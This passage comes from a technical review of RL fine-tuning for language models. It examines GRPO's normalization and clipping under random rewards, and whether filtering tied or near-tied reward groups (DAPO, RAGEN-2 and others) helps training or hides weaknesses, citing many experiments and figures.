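This is true even with normalization, because the advantages in a group always average zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues therefore used random rewards to test whether training algorithms follow the true gradient. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed flat with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also stayed flat with REBEL, a method based on regression. With GRPO, accuracy rose considerably under one random seed and fell under another. PPO, an older algorithm that uses clipping as GRPO does, was also unstable.

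This result supports part of the case for relative updates. Defenders of these updates argue that random scoring errors average out when the advantage is linear in the rewards. RLOO behaved as they would predict, but GRPO did not.

### Random walk or steady drift

A model trained on noise can move in a random walk or a drift. In a random walk, separate runs move in different directions and their average stays where it started, while in a drift all the runs move the same way. The distance covered by a random walk grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so a drift eventually moves the model farther.

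On mathematics, the results that Oertell and colleagues got from different seeds look more like a random walk than a drift. Oertell and colleagues did find a drift in a simpler test, a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO tended to move towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not.

The clip can cause a drift like that. Trainers often make several updates from one batch, and the clip keeps those updates from reinforcing or penalising a token further once its probability has moved about 20% in the direction of the push. A token with a probability of 0.90 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.08. The clip therefore never stops an upward push on that token, but stops a downward push at 0.72. Random pushes in the two directions no longer cancel, and a likely token tends to become more likely. For a token with a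 probability of 0.02, the clip stops both kinds of push, at 0.024 and 0.016.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues used this bias to explain how random rewards can strengthen habits that a model learned in pretraining. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random rewards made outputs less varied across many model families and also attributes this to the clip.

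But the clip doesn't seem to explain the gains in accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without it. With the clip, the model's entropy fell steadily, as the theory predicts, but accuracy sometimes fell too. Without it, entropy rose and accuracy often improved. Removing the clip is risky, though, as a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded.

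Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that the clip's effect is too small to matter, since the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large under their settings. This argument is weaker than their experiments because, under random rewards, the ordinary part mostly cancels over many updates while a bias adds up. A perfectly consistent bias one-seventeenth as large would match the ordinary part's accumulated effect after about 300 updates.

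Updates with no average direction can still have an average effect. For a model choosing between two answers, Chen and colleagues show that random rewards without clipping tend to reduce entropy when the more likely answer has a probability below 0.824 and to increase it above that level. The effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so it is tiny for a single small update. Step size also mattered in the four-answer example, where the average effect on D changed sign between a small step and a large one.

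Stronger models seem to gain more from random rewards. When Chen and colleagues switched to harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wandered for 20 passes through the data without much improvement, while the distilled Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B both improved early on. They explain this with a model of how much signal the right answers lose. In a group of $G$ with $n$ right answers, the expected loss is

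$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

This is the signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards remove all of it on average. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 right answers out of 16 as for 14. It may help explain why some runs are smoother than others, but it can't explain why accuracy rises. The cause of the gains is still unclear.

When the scores in a group are nearly tied, a trainer has reason to be cautious, because the differences between them may not contain any information. A rise in accuracy on one Qwen model doesn't show that they do, since pure noise can also produce a rise.

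### A reward that drove success to zero

In Wang's July 2026 ALFWorld experiments, a small reward for predicting the next observation caused a steady drift that cut success on household tasks to about 0%. Removing the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate. The table shows how the collapse unfolded in models of three sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Early peak in success | First test with no successes |
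|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | no clear peak | step 30 |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | step 85 |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | step 65 |

All three runs ended with agents that predicted every observation correctly, used all 50 allowed steps and finished no tasks. Wang calls this a dark room, after an old puzzle about why a creature that dislikes surprise wouldn't stay somewhere dark and predictable. Larger groups didn't prevent it. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell to zero at training step 135 in groups of eight and at step 80 in groups of sixteen. In both runs, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100% and stayed there.

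When Wang replaced the predictions with random values, success also fell, but the agents didn't settle into a single useless behaviour, because they had no way to earn more of a random reward.

Wang couldn't rescue a run once it had collapsed. Removing the division 70 steps after success reached zero cut the largest advantages from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, but the agents still failed every task in the next 11 tests. By then there were no successes left to reinforce. The prediction reward was also based on changes in accuracy from one step to the next, so it had almost vanished once the predictions were perfect. Phasing the reward out late also failed, but phasing it out early, while the agents were still finishing some tasks, left success at 40.1%.

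Results from other algorithms point to division by a group's standard deviation as a possible cause. GiGPO, which also divides by it, collapsed with the same reward, while PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ did not. RLOO finished at 40.6%, compared with 44.8% without the prediction reward, and REINFORCE++ at 48.4%, compared with 55.2%. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but none of the three algorithms came close to total failure.

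Wang later retested the main 4-billion-parameter models on 140 games each, a more reliable test than the 32-game checks during training.

| Training | Success in 140 games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, three seeds | 40.7%, 42.9%, 48.6% |
| With the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| With the reward, dropping all-fail groups | 40.7% |
| With the reward, no division | 52.9% |
| No reward, no division | 57.9% |

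Dropping all-fail groups had seemed to lower the score by about ten points compared with ordinary GRPO. In the larger test, the gap to the ordinary GRPO run with the same seed is only about two points, well within the margin of error. Removing the division still gives the higher score.

Dropping all-fail groups wouldn't have helped in WebShop, a simulated online shop and Wang's other main environment, because its tasks have graded scores and strict all-fail groups don't form there. In the smaller version of the shop, the prediction reward still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. Task scores within a group were often so close that differences in the prediction reward made up most of the spread, and normalization amplified them as it had among failures in ALFWorld.

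## What filtering tied groups has done in training runs

Under GRPO, every rollout in a tied group has an advantage of zero, so a trainer that drops the group loses no reward gradient. Many trainers drop tied groups, and several teams report that their models learned more as a result. When the ties are exact, the gain must come from something else that changed along with the filter.

### What changes when a trainer drops a tie

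Suppose a batch has $N$ groups, of which only $m$ contain differing rewards. If $g_j$ is the reward gradient from the $j$th of those $m$ groups, the average over the whole batch is

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{m}g_j.$$

A trainer that leaves tied groups out of the average divides the same sum by $m$, which makes the reward gradient $N/m$ times as large. If it also samples new prompts until it has $N$ mixed groups, the gradient stays that large on average but is less noisy, because more groups contribute to it.

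For the smallest model that Yoo and colleagues trained, about 34% of groups were mixed, which left about 87 useful groups in each batch of 256 prompts. Averaging over only those groups, instead of all 256, would make the reward gradient 2.9 times as large. Filling the batch with 256 mixed groups would take about 750 prompts and cut the noise by about 40% compared with averaging over 87 groups.

Most trainers use an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This cancels a constant change in gradient scale. But the share of tied groups varies from batch to batch and drifts over a run, so filtering them out can still change how much each batch affects the model.

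Filtering out tied groups also removes any KL penalty or entropy term that the trainer would have applied to them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of such groups on their own, using 190 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either always solved or never solved in 512 attempts. On these problems the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, so the updates mainly kept the model near its starting point.

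If filtering tied groups helps because it removes their KL and entropy terms, the gain is evidence against the terms as much as for the filter. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained on problems that the starting model solved in at most one of 16 attempts. The KL and entropy terms made training unstable. Removing them only from tied groups reduced the instability, but removing them from every group worked better. On easier problems, with pass rates between 30% and 60%, keeping both terms gave the highest reward. Their final recipe doesn't filter tied groups for either set of problems.

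### DAPO's eight points

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the best-known result in favour of filtering. With their filter, called dynamic sampling, the trainer samples 16 answers per prompt, discards the prompt if all the answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, adding their changes to GRPO one at a time, and scored each version by its average accuracy over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

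| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Also ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Also allowing larger increases in a token's probability | 38% |
| Also penalising very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Also giving every token equal weight | 42% |
| Also using dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling made the largest difference of the five changes. It was added last, so its effect might have been larger or smaller without the other four. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points equals 2.4 more problems solved.

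DAPO has no KL penalty or entropy term, so the gain can't come from removing those. It most likely comes from refilling the batch. Yu and colleagues also give this reason, explaining that as the model improves, more groups contain only right answers, so without replacements the batch has fewer useful prompts.

Another possibility is that some of the eight points came from no longer reinforcing short wrong answers. DAPO's filter counts right answers rather than checking for equal rewards, and by that stage the reward also included a length penalty. Suppose all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong and one is far too long, so that it has a reward of −2 and the others have −1. GRPO would give the long answer an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others +0.26, but dynamic sampling drops the whole group. The result may therefore be partly evidence about all-fail groups, though Yu and colleagues don't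 report how common such groups were.

### What the extra sampling costs

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the compute used by DAPO and GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over 1,000 steps, GRPO used 528 GPU-hours and DAPO used 905, or 1.7 times as many. Most of the difference came from generating answers, which took 104 seconds per step with GRPO and 192 with DAPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 37.9% for GRPO and 39.8% for DAPO, but that gain reflects all of DAPO's changes combined.

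With that much extra work per step, DAPO matches GRPO's total work or does less if it needs no more than about 58% as many steps. In Yu and colleagues' setup, the filtered run sampled more answers but needed fewer steps, so total training time hardly changed. This is partly because a few very long answers often determine how long a step takes, so sampling more short ones alongside them adds little time.

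Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid sampling tied groups by predicting which prompts would produce them. A small model reads each prompt and estimates the policy's pass rate, and the trainer samples answers only if the estimate is between 20% and 80%. With this predictor in place of dynamic sampling, DAPO scored 40.3% and used 530 GPU-hours. The comparison doesn't include a version of DAPO with neither filter, so it doesn't show how much either one adds.

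The predictor also excludes many prompts that would not have tied, including hard ones that the model sometimes solves. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains with a different loss, also gained from a stricter filter. Keeping only prompts for which at least half of the sampled answers were wrong and at least one was right worked significantly better than dropping only exact ties. These results suggest that part of the benefit of refilling comes from which prompts replace the ties.

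A trainer can also try to reduce the number of ties before filtering. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training a model with over a hundred billion parameters, reports that encouraging wider exploration reduced the rate of ties by 17%. After all of the paper's changes, only about 5% of groups still tied, which leaves very few for a filter to remove.

### When the sampling budget stays the same

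If refilling explains the gain, the gain should shrink when the filtered run gets no extra rollouts. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO and DAPO with the same total number of rollouts, 16 per prompt.

| Model and subject | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 34.0% | 34.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, mathematics | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, programming | 23.8% | 25.2% |

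The scores are average accuracy over eight attempts. On mathematics the two methods are nearly equal, even though DAPO includes other changes besides the filter. But the filter cut the time for a step on the smallest model from 34 minutes to 26, because the trainer had fewer rollouts to learn from after sampling.

The paper's own method, AERO, samples eight answers per prompt. If all are wrong, it samples two more at a time until one is right or the shared budget runs out. It trains on only a few answers from each prompt. This roughly halved total compute. Accuracy was 34.5% and 48.0% on the two mathematics runs and 26.4% on programming. The smaller model's lead over GRPO in mathematics is well within what chance could produce, but the programming result is not.

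AERO also keeps some tied groups and gives them a signal. It replaces the group-mean baseline with $(c+1)/(n+2)$, where $c$ is the number of right answers out of $n$. If all eight answers are wrong, the baseline is 0.1 instead of 0, so each answer gets a small penalty. Adding this baseline to plain GRPO raised accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2%, a gain about as small as those from most of the flat penalties tested elsewhere.

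The paper also reports a run that scored 32.9%, below GRPO. The text describes this run as simply filtering out tied groups and keeping the full budget, but the table labels it as AERO without filtering. These descriptions are nearly opposite, so the score can't be used as evidence for or against filtering.

Other runs gave clearer evidence against filtering. When Le and colleagues replaced tied groups with fresh ones, accuracy ended slightly below GRPO's. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy peaked around step 75. After that, the run with dynamic sampling made less progress than the run without it, and each step took over 25% longer.

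Lian's explanation doesn't fit DAPO's filter. It assumes the trainer can remove the right answers to a prompt and then compare the remaining wrong ones with each other. DAPO removes whole groups, so the groups it keeps still have all their right answers. Lian also points out that the filtered run scored higher on the objective the trainer maximises. That would be expected even if the filter had no effect on learning, because removing zeros from a positive average makes it larger.

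A simpler explanation is that the model had already learned most of the game by step 75. After that, refilled batches would consist mostly of the few prompts that still had mixed results, and the model would train on those prompts much more heavily than before. Lian didn't test this explanation. Because the result comes from one small model on one game, it mainly shows that refilling isn't always worth the extra sampling.

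### A higher ceiling from the loss alone

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which training choices still matter in long runs. They fitted each run's pass rate on new problems to the curve

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute used so far and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. A change that only speeds up training affects $B$ or $C_{\text{mid}}$, while one that lets the model learn more raises $A$.

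Leon Ericsson's summary of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that leaving tied prompts out of the loss raised the performance ceiling. The starting algorithm had no KL penalty, so the improvement can't come from removing one. Leaving out ties also adds no new prompts to the batch, which suggests that the improvement comes from rescaling. When half of the 48 prompts in a batch tie, each remaining prompt counts twice as much.

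The effect of filtering may depend on the rest of the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices, including the filter, and then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs reached a similar performance ceiling. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all also made little difference. Their rewards came from a mathematics verifier, so their groups had no near-ties for the division to amplify.

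### Penalties on hard prompts

Gan, Li and colleagues proved in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) that when the pass rate is below 50%, dynamic sampling strengthens the average penalty for a wrong answer more than the average reward for a right one.

The proof is short. Take a wrong answer to a prompt with pass rate $p$. The other $G-1$ answers are also all wrong with probability $(1-p)^{G-1}$, and in that case the answer's advantage is zero. Dropping tied groups removes these zeros from the average, so the average penalty grows by the factor

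$$\alpha^-=\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}.$$

For a right answer, the zeros come from groups in which everything is right, and the factor is

$$\alpha^+=\frac{1}{1-p^{G-1}}.$$

With groups of eight and a pass rate of 10%, the average penalty grows by a factor of 1.92 and the average reward hardly changes. With groups of sixteen, the penalty grows by a factor of 1.26.

The theorem doesn't support Gan and colleagues' conclusion that the filter teaches the model to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of learning from its rare successes. Dropping a tied group doesn't change the advantage of any answer in the remaining groups, and the advantages within each of those groups still add up to zero.

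At a pass rate of 10%, about 430 of every 1,000 groups of eight answers contain only wrong answers. The filter removes these roughly 3,440 wrong answers, which all have an advantage of zero. This raises the average penalty per remaining wrong answer but doesn't change the total penalty. If the trainer refills the batch with groups of the same difficulty, the total penalty and the total reward both grow by a factor of 1.76, so the balance between them stays the same.

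Their remedy still worked well. It doubles the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half are correct, so a single correct answer in a group of sixteen gets +7.75 instead of +3.87. This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 34.6% under DAPO to 39.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Plain GRPO scored 33.7% and 37.7%. The gains suggest that rare successes deserve more weight than normalization gives them, and a trainer could add that weight with or without a filter.

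### Filtering by variance

All of these experiments, except perhaps DAPO's, concern exact ties. The case for a gate is stronger for near-ties, where the reward gradient isn't zero but may be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (April 2026) has the most detailed experiments on near-ties. Wang and colleagues used their relative threshold, often keeping the highest-variance prompts that together supply 90% of a batch's total variance. This removes near-tied groups as well as tied ones.

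They wanted to prevent what they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the problem. To detect it, they calculated how likely the model would be to write a given piece of reasoning for each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning responds to its own prompt, the likelihood should be highest for that prompt. When they compared runs, measures of this kind correlated with success at up to 0.39, while measures of how varied the reasoning was had a slightly negative correlation.

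The main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model for up to 400 updates, with 128 rollouts per update. Wang and colleagues did not replace the filtered rollouts, and they adjusted the loss to keep the step size comparable, so refilling and rescaling are unlikely to explain the gains. The remaining possible explanations are the noise in near-tied groups and the KL and entropy terms.

The paper describes the gradients inconsistently, so it doesn't settle which of these matters more. According to a chart caption, substantial reward gradients remain near zero variance but carry almost no useful signal, in which case the filter would mainly remove reward noise. According to the text, the reward gradients there nearly vanish and the KL and entropy terms drive the update, so the filter would mainly remove the effect of those terms. In separate runs, changing the strength of the KL and entropy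 terms rarely produced a clear improvement, which favours the noise explanation.

### Gains and losses by algorithm

Wang and colleagues tested the filter with four algorithms on four tasks: Countdown, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), FrozenLake (a walk across a slippery grid), and MetaMathQA (mathematics questions that allow several tries). The table gives the success rate without the filter and then with it.

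| Task | PPO | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.9% → 28.9% | 12.1% → 21.1% | 16.2% → 21.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% |
| FrozenLake | 67.0% → 77.9% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 23.2% → 23.8% |
| MetaMathQA | 92.6% → 93.2% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 91.2% → 92.6% |
| Countdown | 97.9% → 97.9% | 95.7% → 97.9% | 95.7% → 97.3% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| Reported average change, in points | +6.9 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +0.8 |

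The four changes in the GRPO column average about 2.4 points, not the reported 3.7. Nearly all of the 2.4 points comes from Sokoban.

PPO gained the most, 6.9 points, but unlike the others it estimates the baseline with a second network instead of the group mean. Eight identical rewards can still produce nonzero advantages when the network's estimate is off, and dropping the tie then removes some reward gradient. PPO's gain is therefore weak evidence of what dropping ties would do for GRPO.

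The DAPO column is the best evidence on near-ties, because DAPO had already dropped exact ties. Filtering by variance added 5.1 points on Sokoban and 2.8 on MetaMathQA, which have graded rewards, and 2.1 and 1.6 points on the two tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. On those two tasks, any group that isn't an exact tie contains both successes and failures, so the extra filtering removed groups with very few successes or very few failures.

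Dr. GRPO gained the least from filtering. This fits the argument about noise, because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so near-tied groups already have little influence. But its success rate on FrozenLake was 23.2%, about a third of what the other algorithms reached, so something else may have been limiting it.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size and type of model. With filtering, success rose in 30 of the 40 combinations of model, algorithm and task, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 2. The largest drop was 3.0 points, for GRPO on FrozenLake. The largest gains came from a model that can read images, whose success on FrozenLake rose from 16.0% to 69.5% with text input and from 19.5% to 79.0% with image input. Gaps that large suggest the unfiltered runs had got stuck.

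All of these figures compare the highest success rate each run reached. A peak is partly luck, since it is the best of many noisy measurements. It also doesn't reflect what happened afterwards, so comparing peaks would miss the benefit of a filter that prevents a late collapse. The paper's other tables give a rough idea of the variation. For PPO on Sokoban, in what appears to be the same setup, they list 15.6% without the filter and 23.6% with it, compared with 12.9% and 28.9% in the table above. The filter helps in both cases, but differences of one or two points elsewhere could easily be chance.

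How a trainer divides rollouts among prompts can matter as much as the filter. The 15.6% and 23.6% come from 8 prompts with 16 rollouts each. PPO doesn't need groups, and when Wang and colleagues ran it on 128 prompts with one rollout each, it also reached 23.6%, without a filter. With 32 prompts and 4 rollouts each, it reached 24.2% without the filter and 27.4% with it. Filtering also made each step 26% to 41% faster, because fewer rollouts went into the update.

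### Training on one quarter of the groups

Wang and colleagues tested whether reward variance matters by splitting each Sokoban batch into quarters according to variance and training four models, each on a different quarter.

| Groups used for training | Reward variance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% |
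| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% |

The results fall into two levels, about 20% for groups with a wide spread and about 11% for groups that are tied or nearly tied. The paper describes a steady decline from the top quarter to the bottom, but the lowest quarter did slightly better than the third.

The model trained on the top quarter also beat the unfiltered runs, which used all the groups and reached between 12.9% and 15.6%. The low-variance groups seem to have made training worse rather than merely failing to help, which supports filtering them out. Noisy rewards and the KL and entropy terms were present in every run, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

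Wang and colleagues also tried keeping every prompt but only half of its rollouts, the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. The success rate reached 16.8%, compared with 23.6% when they filtered whole prompts. Keeping only the extremes of a near-tied group increases the spread of its rewards without making the differences more meaningful.

### When variance is a poor guide

Reward variance can come from luck instead of skill. On FrozenLake, Wang and colleagues varied how often the agent slips in a random direction. The filter clearly helped when up to half of the movement was random. At 80% and above, the advantage disappeared because equally good attempts could earn very different rewards. A judge with large random errors would cause the same problem, since it can give equally bad answers very different scores.

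A relative threshold can also hurt training when every group in the batch is informative. In a separate GRPO run on FrozenLake, the groups had fairly similar variances, with the lowest about 40% of the average. The filter still removed some of them, and success fell by 5.0 points. On Sokoban, where some groups had almost no variance and others had a lot, filtering raised success by 3.2 and 4.6 points in two comparable runs. Wang and colleagues suggest checking before training how much the groups' variances differ, by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. The ratio was 0.33 for the FrozenLake run and above 1.1 for both Sokoban runs.

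*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tested a variance filter on paragraph revision and medical questions, where answers can't be checked exactly. The method rewards reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable, so rewards are often close but rarely tied exactly. Without a filter, the trained model beat the original in 57.8% of comparisons on paragraph revision and 54.2% on medical questions. A filter based on the variance over the whole reference answer raised these figures to 58.6% and 55.2%.

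Most words in a long reference answer are equally easy to predict whatever the reasoning was, so they dilute the variance. Measuring variance only on the tenth of the tokens that varied most between rollouts gave 59.8% and 55.7%. The gains are small but consistent, which suggests that a variance filter works better when it measures the part of the reward that depends on quality.

These variance filters don't check whether any attempt was acceptable, so on Sokoban they would keep a group of eight failed attempts if some got much further than others. Wang's experiment on household tasks is still the closest test of dropping such groups.

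## Whether skipping hides what a model cannot do

When a trainer drops every group in which all the answers failed, the remaining prompts are ones the model can solve at least some of the time. A score calculated from only those prompts overstates the model's ability. Critics of gates worry that a weakness could last through a whole training run without appearing on any of the developer's charts.

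With right-or-wrong rewards, plain GRPO gets no reward gradient from a group whose samples all fail, even if the group stays in the batch, so dropping it isn't what stops the model from learning. The concerns are what the training record leaves out and which prompts replace the dropped ones in the batch.

### A pass rate that rises while the model gets worse

Suppose a training set has 500 algebra problems, which the model solves half the time, and 500 geometry problems, which it solves 5% of the time. The trainer samples eight answers to each problem and drops any group whose answers all get the same reward. Later in the run, the model still solves the algebra problems half the time but solves the geometry problems only 1% of the time.

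| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate, geometry | 5% | 1% |
| True pass rate, all problems | 27.5% | 25.5% |
| Geometry groups kept, out of 500 | 168 | 39 |
| Pass rate in the kept geometry groups | 14.9% | 12.9% |
| Pass rate in all kept groups | 41.1% | 47.3% |

The pass rate in the kept groups rises by six points only because most of the geometry groups have dropped out of the average. The model hasn't improved at anything, and its true pass rate falls by two points.

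Reporting the pass rate separately for each subject barely helps. The trainer keeps only mixed groups, and a mixed group of eight contains at least one right answer, so the pass rate in kept groups can't fall below 12.5%. The share of geometry groups that the trainer drops, which rises from 66% to 92%, is much more revealing.

A trainer can avoid the false rise by averaging the rewards before filtering, but published reward curves don't always include every prompt. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a version that reuses stored answers. They left out prompts for which they had no correct answer, new or stored. They explain that this made the comparison fairer, but it also means the curves omit the prompts on which the model was failing completely.

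Dropping groups also changes the mix of training tasks. According to *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026), a task's actual share of the batch is proportional to its intended share multiplied by the fraction of its groups that are mixed. In the example, algebra and geometry each have half of the prompts, but algebra supplies 75% of the kept groups early on and 93% later. If the trainer refills the batch in these proportions, the model gets more and more practice at the subject it already handles better.

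Raj and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on English and eight Indian languages, and dropped tied groups. They can't work out what mix of tasks the model actually trained on, because their logs don't identify the groups that the trainer discarded.

One version of the model gained 36 points on the MATH benchmark but lost 19 on a test of finding answers in passages written in Indian languages. On the English version of that test, it gained 12. Raj and colleagues don't blame the filter for the loss. The training tasks didn't include finding answers in Indian-language passages, so even a perfect log of dropped groups would not have shown the decline, and only a separate test of the skill could reveal it.

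A gate that requires a minimum spread in rewards can remove far more groups than those with exact ties. When Raj and colleagues trained a second version of the model to follow instructions in Indian languages, the rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05 in 44% of groups. A gate at 0.05 would have dropped all of these groups, although their figures imply that only about 8% of groups were exact ties. They kept the groups that weren't exactly tied and limited how much dividing by the standard deviation could amplify the differences in reward.

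### The bias on hard prompts

The same selection causes the bias that Yang and colleagues found in the baseline of mixed groups, which is too high on average for prompts with a pass rate below 50%. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average baseline is

$$\mathbb E[\bar r\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-(1-p)^G-p^G}.$$

The numerator is the expected share of right answers, not counting groups in which every answer is right. The denominator is the probability that the group is mixed. With a 5% pass rate and groups of eight, the result is 14.9%, as in the table.

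A right answer to this prompt should get an advantage of +0.95 and a wrong one −0.05, measured against the true pass rate and without dividing by the standard deviation. In mixed groups, right answers get +0.83 on average and wrong ones get −0.145. Right answers get less only because each answer is included in its own group's mean, which scales advantages by a constant factor of 7/8. The penalty on wrong answers is nearly three times too large because the average covers only mixed groups.

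Dropping tied groups leaves the total penalty unchanged, so the larger average doesn't make training harsher on hard prompts. The same is true of the penalties that Gan and colleagues calculated. But the bias misleads a developer or prompt-selection program that estimates difficulty from the kept groups alone.

Yang and colleagues still got better results by correcting for it. Their method keeps a running estimate of the model's overall pass rate and compares each group's pass rate with it. On prompts that are harder than usual, the method gives right answers more weight and wrong answers less. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.5% under GRPO to 48.7%. On MATH-500, accuracy improved by 3.4% on the hardest problems and hardly changed on the others.

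That gain may show only that rare successes should get more weight, as the results of Gan and colleagues also suggest. The correction can't help when every answer to a prompt fails, because it multiplies an advantage that is already zero.

### What eight failures prove

To measure how little a single all-fail group proves, find the highest pass rate that is still reasonably compatible with it by setting the probability of eight failures to 5%:

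$$(1-p)^8=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx0.31.$$

Eight failures in eight attempts rule out only pass rates above 31%, at 95% confidence. Sixteen straight failures lower that limit to 17%, 64 lower it to 4.6%, and 299 lower it to 1%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the related point that training never measures the pass rate directly. Eight rollouts give only one of nine possible results, from 0/8 to 8/8.

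A list of dropped prompts can consist mostly of problems that the model can solve. Suppose the model samples eight answers per prompt, has a 20% pass rate on each of 900 prompts, and can't solve another 100 at all. On one pass through the data, all eight answers will fail on about 151 of the 900 and on all of the 100, so about 60% of the dropped prompts are ones the model can solve. If the model stays the same, only about 4 of the 900 will fail completely on three passes in a row, along with all of the 100. Repeated failure is therefore much stronger evidence that the model can't solve a prompt than a single failed group is, although real pass rates are more spread out and don't separate so neatly.

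### Prompts that learn slowly

If skipping keeps weaknesses in place, the prompts on which a model improves least should be the ones the trainer rarely uses. Chen and colleagues found a puzzling group of hard prompts, which they called unlearnable. The three small models they trained sometimes answered these prompts correctly, but still got fewer than 10% of attempts right at the end of training. These prompts made up 17% to 30% of those on which each model started with a pass rate below 10%.

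A shortage of right answers didn't seem to cause the gap between these prompts and other hard ones. The gap remained when Chen and colleagues gave every prompt one right answer and seven wrong ones in each update, reusing stored answers where necessary. It also remained with groups of 64 answers.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, published in September 2026, repeated the experiment with five training runs of a half-billion-parameter model, using 1,023 mathematics problems, groups of eight responses and the original labels. The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable prompts, but slowly. Their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for the hard prompts that Chen and colleagues had labelled learnable and 0.380 for easy ones. The study compares these rates instead of the final rewards because prompts leave the record when all eight responses get the same reward,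 so the average covers different prompts late in a run than at the start.

The slow prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for the learnable ones. Each of the 156 prompts in this part of the study contributed in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt but still improved slowly. If improvement were proportional to the number of contributing updates, the slow prompts would have improved at 68% of the learnable rate, but they improved at 38%. This counts against the simplest form of the worry, that the model stays weak on some prompts only because the trainer never uses them.

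But the comparison leaves out the prompts the worry applies to most. Chen and colleagues removed every prompt that never earned a reward before assigning labels. These made up between 23.5% and 47.2% of the hard prompts, depending on the model. In the later study, 292 prompts had a measured pass rate of at most 10%, and judging from its counts, 64 of these earned no reward in any of the five runs. Those 64 never produced a mixed group, so they contributed nothing to training.

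Some prompts that go without a reward are still solvable. Of the 292, 218 earned no reward in at least one of the five runs, and the model solved 116 of those at least once when it later made 128 attempts at each. In all, it solved 181 of the 292 at least once. (One passage describes the 181 as prompts with no right answers, but the other counts add up only if they are the solved ones.)

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* also calculates how much a list of hard prompts would change if the same model were tested again. With eight attempts per prompt and a threshold of 10%, a prompt counts as hard only if all eight fail, so the calculation applies directly to a list of all-fail groups. Two such lists would share 63% of the prompts that appear on either one. If each list had 100 prompts, about 77 would be on both. Raising the overlap from 63% to 90% would take 242 attempts per prompt. To test the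 method, the study fixed predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data, and both results fell within the predicted ranges.

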